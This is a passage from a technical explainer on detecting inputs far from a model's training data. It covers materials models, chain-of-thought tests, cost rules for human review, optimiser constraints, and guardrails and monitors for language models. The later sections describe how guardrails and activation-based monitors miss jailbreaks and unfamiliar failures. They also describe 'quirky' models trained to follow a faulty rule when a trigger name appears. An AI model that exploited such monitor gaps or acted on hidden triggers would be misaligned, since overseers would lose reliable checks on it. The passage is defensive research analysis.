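A model can also combine parts that it has learned separately. Suppose the training data for a shop's prices contain baskets of up to five apples, at 2 each, and baskets of up to five pears, at 3 each, but no mixed baskets. A model that adds up the prices of the items will predict 50 for a basket of ten apples and ten pears. This is correct if the shop charges the same price per item in every basket, but wrong if it gives a discount on mixed baskets, and the training data can't show whether it does.

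### Materials with unfamiliar elements

Chemistry allows a large test of these ideas because compounds are combinations of a limited number of elements. In *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials* (2024, published in *Communications Materials* in 2025), Li, Rubungo and colleagues trained models to predict formation energy, the energy change when a compound forms from its elements. They used three databases, with about 76,000, 146,000 and one million entries. In each of more than 700 tests, they removed one group of materials from the training data, such as every compound containing magnesium or every crystal with a particular symmetry, and tested the model on that group.

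They scored the predictions with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average of the test data. Most tests were easy. In the database with 146,000 entries, a neural network designed for crystal structures scored above 0.95 for 85% of the elements they left out, although its training data contained no examples of those elements bonding with anything. Boosted decision trees, a much simpler kind of model, did so for 68%. The network also scored above 0.95 for every detailed symmetry class (space group) they left out.

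How a model describes elements largely explains whether it can make correct predictions about one missing from its training data. The successful models use properties such as an element's row and column in the periodic table and how strongly it attracts electrons, which place the missing element among familiar ones. The common alternative, one-hot encoding, gives each element its own position in a list, with a 1 there and 0 everywhere else. Any two elements are then √2 apart, so chlorine is no closer to bromine than to iron, and the model has no basis for a guess about a new element. Fu, Omee and Hu (2024), in *Physical Encoding Improves OOD Performance in Deep Learning Materials Property Prediction*, likewise found that replacing one-hot encoding with physical properties significantly improved predictions for unfamiliar materials.

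Even a model trained on a small data set can make accurate predictions for an element it has not seen, if its inputs describe the materials well. Li and colleagues trained boosted trees on about 1,200 structures made from only six metals, from chromium to copper, leaving out one metal at a time. The models scored 0.87 to 0.93 on the omitted metals, compared with 0.93 on familiar data. By contrast, a language model given text descriptions of the materials did worst in most of the tests with missing elements, possibly because it treats each element's symbol as an unrelated token.

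They then drew a two-dimensional map of the model's own descriptions of the materials, estimated the density of the training data at each test material, and counted the material as covered if the density was above a fixed cut-off. When they left magnesium out of the training data, 76% of the magnesium compounds were covered, and the predictions for the rest were much worse. When they left out oxygen, 87% of the oxygen compounds were not covered. Predictions for those compounds had an R² near 0, compared with above 0.9 for the covered ones. Other researchers had earlier trained models on simpler materials and taken their success on materials with five or more elements as a sign of a new ability in large models. On the map, 92% of the materials with five or more elements were covered.

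These results count against a crude detector that flags any material with a new element, since most of the predictions it rejected would be accurate. They also support the closeness assumption, if the builder measures distance in a space that reflects chemistry. The average error fell as density rose, but some materials in dense regions had large errors and some in sparse regions had small ones.

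The map itself may be unreliable. Balestriero and colleagues took the corners of a high-dimensional cube, each of which is outside the hull of the others, and mapped them in two dimensions with eight common methods. All eight methods made corners appear to lie among the others. They didn't test the method used to map the materials, but it also reduces many dimensions to two. Li and colleagues also call their easy tests interpolation because the test materials lie in dense regions, not because they lie inside the hull, so the two papers' findings can be compatible even though they are described in opposite terms.

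The learned relationship didn't carry over in the hard tests, with hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen. The models consistently overestimated the energies of hydrogen compounds, but the neural network's predictions still had a correlation of 0.7 with the true values, so they could be useful for ranking materials. When the training set without hydrogen grew from 10,000 to a million entries, the average error on hydrogen compounds rose about fivefold, even though the error on materials like those in the training set kept falling.

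### Language models on new combinations

Such tests are harder to run on commercial language models because outsiders don't know what is in the training data. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by training their own models from scratch on an artificial task. They wanted to know whether chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer, works on problems unlike the training examples.

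The task uses two operations on short strings of letters. One replaces each letter with the letter 13 places later in the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. The model has to apply two operations in a row and write down the intermediate steps.

When the test used the same pairs of operations as the training data, every response was entirely correct. When the researchers trained a model on three of the four possible pairs and tested it on the fourth, only 0.01% of responses were entirely correct. If the test pair included an operation missing from the training data, none were. Models trained on strings of four letters also failed on strings of three or five.

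Models often got the intermediate steps right and the answer wrong, or the answer right and the steps wrong. A model trained without examples of moving the first letter to the end twice wrote correct steps for that pair but almost always gave the wrong answer. A model trained on the two operations in one order and tested on the other got 100% of the answers right and 0% of the steps. Both orders give the same result (APPLE becomes CCYRN either way), so a model could reach the right answer by following the order it had learned. Someone who checked only the answers would have counted this as a success on a new kind of problem.

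These experiments show clearly that a model can master combinations of operations without learning to recombine those operations. They are weaker evidence that language models in general can't recombine operations. Training on only three pairs does little to make a model learn each operation separately, but training on thousands of combinations might. The model also generalised quickly after a further round of training in which the missing pair made up only about 0.015% of the data.

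Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their strings of letters lack the richness of natural language. They saw similar trends when they trained two existing models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, on the same task, but those models are small by current standards. They also cite studies in which models did generalise. In one, models learned to do arithmetic on longer numbers only when the encoding of each digit's position reflected the structure of the calculation. Others found reliable generalisation when the training and test problems shared an underlying structure. Both findings fit the idea that a model succeeds far from its training data when it has the right form or the right parts.

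Their paper also includes a theorem that limits the expected test error to the training error plus 2BΔ and a small term for sample size. B is the largest possible loss on one example, and Δ is the largest difference between the probabilities that the training and test sources give to the same set of inputs. Like the Lipschitz limit, this is only an upper limit, so it can't show that a model must fail. If the test contains only combinations that never occur in training, Δ is 1 and the limit on an error rate is at least 2, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 1.

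### Language models on unsolved problems

Open problems in mathematics provide evidence on the other side. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test with 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a catalogue of such problems, chose them for their importance and difficulty from the 652 still unsolved in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

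Epoch AI gave five models one attempt at each of the 68 problems, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four models solved none. In further attempts with larger budgets and different set-ups, GPT-6 Astra solved three more. It succeeded in all six attempts at one problem but in only one of three attempts at two others. The attempts cost more than $220,000 in total.

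No proof of any of the 68 statements was known in August 2026, so a model trained before then can't have memorised one. Epoch AI's results page *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), updated on 29 October, lists 17 of the problems as solved by people or AI systems, many through a single release of proofs by OpenAI. The published training cut-offs of the models Epoch AI had tested were all earlier than the first solution.

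Epoch AI did not measure how far any of these problems was from the models' training data. A problem can be close to the training data even if its proof is missing, because the data may include closely related theorems and every technique that the proof needs. In that case, the model combined them. During each attempt, the models could also search an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. The results show that a model can produce correct answers that nobody had written down, but they can't show that models stay accurate as problems get farther from the training data.

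The 63 problems that GPT-6 Astra never solved also don't show that distance from the training data causes failure, because Bloom chose all of them for their difficulty. The models also had to translate their arguments into Lean, which can take far longer than finding them. An 18-page proof of an earlier result on a different Erdős problem became 1.2 million lines of Lean.

These successes differ from the others because the proof checker rejects almost every wrong proof, whereas the fruit sorter outputs an answer for the cucumber whether or not it is right. Where such a check exists, people can decide whether to trust a result without knowing the distance from the training data.

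## Acting on an alarm

When a detector flags an input, a system can withhold the model's answer, ask a person, switch to a simpler fallback, or use the answer and log the case for labelling later. The fruit sorter's tray combines the first two. Logging alone doesn't protect anyone at the time, but it provides the labels a builder needs to improve the model.

### What a review is worth

Suppose a review costs 1, an error costs 50, and the model's answer is wrong with probability p. Using the answer without review costs 50p on average, so a review is worthwhile when 50p > 1, or p > 2%. This assumes the reviewer is always right. If the reviewer is wrong 1% of the time, the cut-off rises to 3%.

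The rule requires a probability of error, and neither a novelty score nor a conformal p-value is one. A conformal p-value compares an input's score with those of familiar inputs, without accounting for the model's errors. The builder has to use labelled cases to convert distance into error probability, either by measuring the error rate in each distance group or by fitting a smooth curve to the errors.

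In the earlier example with 1,000 labelled cases, the error rates in the four distance groups were 2%, 4%, 8% and 26%. The nearest group is exactly at the cut-off and the other three are above it. The total costs of several policies are:

| Policy | Reviews | Errors left | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use every answer | 0 | 100 | 5,000 |
| Review everything | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Review all but the nearest group | 750 | 5 | 1,000 |
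| Review the 500 least confident cases | 500 | 5 | 750 |
| Review every case that is far or unconfident | 350 | 3 | 500 |

At these prices, using distance alone saves nothing compared with reviewing everything, but using distance and confidence together halves the cost. If an error cost only 10, the cut-off would be 10%. Reviewing only the farthest group would then cost 250 + 35 × 10 = 600, compared with 1,000 for reviewing everything or nothing.

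Small samples make the rule hard to apply near the cut-off. Five errors in 250 cases could come from a true error rate below 1% or above 4%, so the builder can't be sure whether the nearest group needs reviewing.

### When stopping is not safe

The consequences of abstaining depend on what the system is doing at that moment. A conveyor belt can be stopped until a reviewer responds. A car travelling at 30 metres per second covers 60 metres in the two seconds a driver might take to look up, and braking to a halt on a motorway can cause the collision that the alarm was meant to prevent. Abandoning a landing is less risky while the aircraft is still high than when it is just above the runway.

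A fallback helps only if it does better than the model on the flagged inputs. Suppose the model is wrong on 26% of them. A simpler fallback controller that is wrong 10% of the time overall might be wrong on 40% of the flagged inputs, for example because fog that makes an image unusual also obscures the view of the controller's sensor. Switching to it would then cause more errors, so the builder should test the fallback on flagged inputs.

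False alarms also add up quickly. A camera that takes ten images a second, with a false-alarm rate of 5%, gives a false alarm every two seconds on average. If the system acts only after three flags in a row, and the images are independent, that falls to about one every 14 minutes. But successive images look alike, so in practice false alarms would come in runs. Waiting for the third image also takes another 0.2 seconds, or 6 metres of travel.

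It is often better to avoid leaving the bounding volume than to respond to an alarm afterwards. The robot planner of Knuth and colleagues chooses only movements inside its bounding volume, so there is less need for an alarm.

### When an optimiser chooses the inputs

Engineers also use models to search for the best design or control setting. The search tends to find inputs where the model's predictions are better than the true results. Suppose 1,000 designs are equally good, and the model's errors on them are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The design with the highest predicted value will look about 3.2 units better than it is. If the errors are larger beyond the training data, the search will tend to select inputs there. A miss rate measured on randomly chosen inputs doesn't show how often the detector will miss bad inputs during a search, because an optimiser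 may find the few that the detector accepts.

Schweidtmann, Weber and colleagues (2021), in *Obey validity limits of data-driven models through topological data analysis*, add the boundary of the training data to the optimisation problem as a constraint. Their method has three steps:

1. Look for holes and separate clusters in the training data. The method links points that are within a distance ε of each other and gradually increases ε. A hole or gap that lasts over a wide range of ε is probably real.
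2. If there are holes or clusters, fit a one-class support vector machine. Otherwise, use the convex hull.
3. Search for the input with the best predicted value, among those inside the boundary.

They tested both boundaries on eight two-dimensional data sets of different shapes. For each, they trained a neural network to imitate a known formula and then searched for the input with the lowest output. Because they knew the formula, they could check how wrong the network was at the chosen point. Five of the results were:

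| Shape of the data | Lowest output, convex hull | Error there | Lowest output, one-class boundary | Error there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banana | −5.2 | 8.52 | −4.3 | 0.11 |
| Two circles | −5.1 | 3.65 | −4.8 | 0.01 |
| Box | −5.4 | 2.14 | −4.5 | 0.07 |
| Box with a hole | −6.4 | 1.65 | −4.8 | 0.70 |
| Second box | −4.2 | 0.05 | −3.8 | 0.05 |

For the banana, the optimiser chose a point in the hollow of the curve, inside the hull but away from the data. The network's output there was −5.2, while the true value was about 3.3. The one-class boundary excluded that point. The boundary worked less well on the box with a hole, where the optimiser chose a point in the wrong part of the data, although the true value there was only slightly worse than the best available.

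The method's first step detects holes and gaps but can't distinguish a curved shape from a convex one. The method would therefore have selected the hull for the banana-shaped data, where the hull did worst. A builder with the resources to use the one-class boundary has good reason to do so even when the first step finds no holes or gaps.

An optimiser can handle the constraint quickly, at least for small problems. Written out in full, the constraint adds two variables for every support vector. Schweidtmann and colleagues substituted these away, leaving only the two inputs as variables, and their solver then finished each problem in less than a second instead of between 140 and more than 1,000 seconds.

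The method was also tested on a unit that recovers sulfur from refinery gas. An operator has to set an air flow so that the waste gas contains twice as much hydrogen sulphide as sulfur dioxide. Two networks predicted the concentrations from 20 measurements, using about 10,000 records from a plant in Italy. The data had holes and a separate cluster, so the method used the one-class boundary. In 0.33 seconds, it found a setting at which the networks predicted almost no imbalance. Without a physical model of the plant, nobody could check whether the setting would work, so this example shows only that the calculation is practical.

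### Tight concepts and good new options

A proposal from AI safety research applies the same idea to learning concepts. *Open-Category Classification*, an online essay, opens with a passage from a talk that uses burritos as an example. Given five burritos, the system should learn a region that covers as little as possible beyond them but leaves enough room to make a new burrito "that's not molecularly identical to the previous ones". With an ordinary classifier like the fruit sorter, an optimiser asked for the best burrito could choose something very strange that still falls on the burrito side of the line.

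The essay suggests penalizing the classifier during training for the share of the input space it assigns to known classes. A second penalty, on complexity, stops the boundary from wrapping around each example. The classifier might leave out a few stray examples at first, but more examples of the same kind would eventually push the boundary outwards. A commenter points out that the volume penalty has to be added to the ordinary training loss. If the two were multiplied, a classifier that called everything unknown would have a volume of 0 and therefore a perfect score.

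The essay reports no experiments, and it concedes that the volume is intractable to calculate exactly for images. A more basic problem is that a tight region also forbids good new options. Suppose each burrito has ten independent measurements, and the region is the smallest box around the five examples. A sixth ordinary burrito has a 2/6 chance of setting a new minimum or maximum on each measurement, so the box would reject it with probability 1 − (2/3)¹⁰ ≈ 98.3%.

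The second box in the table above is a measured case of the same problem. The one-class boundary ruled out a point where the network was wrong by only 0.05, and the optimiser had to accept a worse one. How much room to leave depends on which variations are harmless, and five examples aren't enough to determine that. The system could propose an option outside the region and ask a person about it. Each answer becomes a new example, so the region grows where somebody has checked. This is practical only if there are few enough questions for a person to answer.

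### Guardrails for language models

A guardrail checks the prompts or answers of a language model. Most guardrails are classifiers trained on examples of harmful text, so new kinds of attack can get past them. Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Trust The Typical*, instead model only safe prompts and flag departures from them. Their method, T3, which Ganguly and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR, works as follows:

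1. Three separate encoders turn each prompt into lists of numbers.
2. For each encoder, T3 draws a ball around every safe reference prompt, reaching to its k-th nearest neighbour, and a similar ball around the new prompt.
3. It records whether the new prompt is inside any reference ball, how many such balls contain it, what share of the reference prompts lie in the new prompt's own ball, and whether any do.
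4. It fits a one-class support vector machine, or a mixture of bell curves, to the resulting 12 numbers for safe prompts.

The paper's main measure seems to be the share of harmful prompts that T3 misses when it flags 5% of safe ones, although the paper describes it as the share of safe prompts flagged when T3 catches 95% of harmful ones. One benchmark had 600 harmful and 1,500 safe test prompts, and T3's values there are multiples of 1/600 (22.17% is 133/600), which fits a share of the harmful prompts rather than the safe ones.

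On that reading, the support-vector version missed 2.0% of the harmful texts in OffensEval, a collection of offensive language, while DuoGuard, the trained guardrail the paper chose for comparison, missed 75.2%. Perspective API, a commercial service, missed 51.7% there but did slightly better than T3 on another collection, CivilComments (14.1% compared with 17.2%). T3 did worse on attacks, missing 17.3% of the prompts in AdvBench, 58.5% in HarmBench and 87.6% in XSTest, where its AUROC was 0.58. XSTest is known for harmless prompts with alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) reports that a trained guardrail wrongly flagged 4.8% of those harmless prompts, though this is a different measure.

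Ganguly and colleagues also report far fewer refusals of harmless requests on the OR-Bench benchmark. If the false-alarm rate was fixed at 5%, those figures aren't evidence of this. T3 had also trained on 3,500 safe prompts from OR-Bench itself, so these prompts resembled its training data. When the "safe" training examples contained a lot of toxic text, as in the HH-RLHF data set, T3 and every other method did no better than guessing. But T3 achieved an AUROC of 0.98 against an attack that disguises harmful requests as study questions.

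The best figures also call for caution because a prompt's score depends on its batch. The ball around a new prompt reaches to its neighbours among the other prompts being tested. In these tests, all the harmful prompts in a batch came from one collection and probably resembled each other. Without the two statistics that use this ball, the miss rate rose from less than 2% to between 21% and 35% in four comparisons. A live system that receives an occasional harmful prompt among many safe ones might not get the same benefit.

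T3's test scores may also partly reflect its ability to recognise where a text came from, a problem Lee and Kang found with images. Fomin (2026) found in *When Benchmarks Lie* that prompt classifiers scored 8.0 to 16.5 AUROC points higher in ordinary cross-validation than on a data set left out of training. A classifier could identify which collection a prompt came from 96.6% of the time.

T3 can respond quickly because it can check an answer every 20 tokens (short pieces of text) as the model writes it, and stop the model partway through. These checks added 1.5% to the running time with 500 prompts and about 6% with 5,000.

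No independent test of T3 seems to have appeared, but Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested the general idea with a simpler detector in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*. They trained a guard model to recognise unsafe conversations, leaving seven kinds of failure out of its training data. They then combined the guard model with a second measure, the Mahalanobis distance of its activations from those of safe conversations. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the combination caught an average of 44.8% of the unfamiliar failures, compared with 38.8% for the guard model alone. The rate rose from 46.3% to 64.7% for jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, but only from 0% to 1.8% for insecure computer code.

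The combined monitor flagged 98.4% of harmless conversations translated into Swahili, while the guard model alone flagged none. A developer who blocked every flagged conversation would have shut out almost all Swahili speakers. T3's multilingual tests don't rule out the same problem, because they compared harmful prompts in each language with safe prompts from one general collection. A detector that reacted to the language itself could have done well on them.

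### Anomalies in a model's activations

A model can process an ordinary-looking prompt in an unusual way. Mechanistic anomaly detection tries to catch this by comparing the model's internal activations with those on trusted examples. Researchers test it on "quirky" models trained to answer correctly when the prompt mentions Alice and to use a faulty rule when it mentions Bob. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) fitted a bell curve to measurements from every layer on Alice's easy questions, then used the Mahalanobis distance to separate Bob's hard questions from Alice's.

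Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, suspected that such detectors were partly recognising the names Alice and Bob. They replaced each with 16 names and tested the detectors on names absent from the trusted examples. Detection stayed the same or got worse on all but one task.

Johnston and colleagues' best detector had an average AUROC of 0.936 on Mistral 7B but only 0.791 on Llama 3.1 8B. It also used unlabelled examples from the test data, which aren't available the first time something goes wrong. No detector worked on every model and task, and they recommend the technique only for low-stakes uses for now.

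On Llama, the best detector did slightly better on questions where Bob's rule gave the same answer as Alice's (0.806) than on those where the answers differed (0.766). It was therefore detecting an unusual method, whether or not the answer was wrong. Such an alarm is a good reason to investigate the answer rather than discard it automatically.

### Drift and refitting

A detector fitted once becomes outdated as its inputs change. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a trained guardrail that the security company Sangfor deployed on 30 March 2026. Between April and June, its developers monitored live traffic for threats it missed. They selected six (three new ways of disguising a request and three new kinds of harmful content) and trained a new version of the guardrail for each. The original was trained on about 200,000 records, but gaps still appeared within three months.

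A rising alarm rate is the usual sign of drift for a bounding volume. But as in the blood-pressure example, the alarm rate can't show whether the model's answers are still right. People therefore need to label a random sample of accepted inputs as well as the flagged ones, because labeling only the flagged ones would miss the errors inside the volume.

Refitting can remove false alarms with little data. When Feng and colleagues added 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the examples used to compute their distance score, the share of such conversations flagged fell from 98.4% to 7.6%, and the monitor caught as many of the unfamiliar failures as before. But the refit left the guard model unchanged, so it was no better at judging Swahili. The benchmark contained no harmful Swahili conversations, so it can't measure how many the refitted monitor would miss.

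Refitting automatically on whatever the detector accepts is riskier. Suppose the fruit sorter's builder refits the circle every month, setting its radius 5% beyond the farthest object accepted so far. If an object turns up near the edge every month and the centre stays in place, the radius grows from 2.3 to 2.3 × 1.05¹⁶ ≈ 5.02 in 16 months. The circle then contains the cucumber, which is 5 from the centre, although nobody has checked any of the sorter's answers during that time.

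A different refitting rule can shrink the volume instead. If the builder sets the threshold each month to accept 95% of the inputs accepted the month before, the detector accepts only 0.95¹³ ≈ 51% of familiar inputs after 12 refits. In both cases, the detector's earlier decisions move the boundary without any new evidence about the model's accuracy.

The builder can prevent this by enlarging the volume only where people have checked the model's answers. If the model correctly answers all of about 150 randomly chosen cases from the new region, the builder can be 95% confident that the error rate there is below the cost rule's 2% cut-off. Retesting a fixed set of known foreign objects after every refit would also show whether the circle had grown to include the cucumber.
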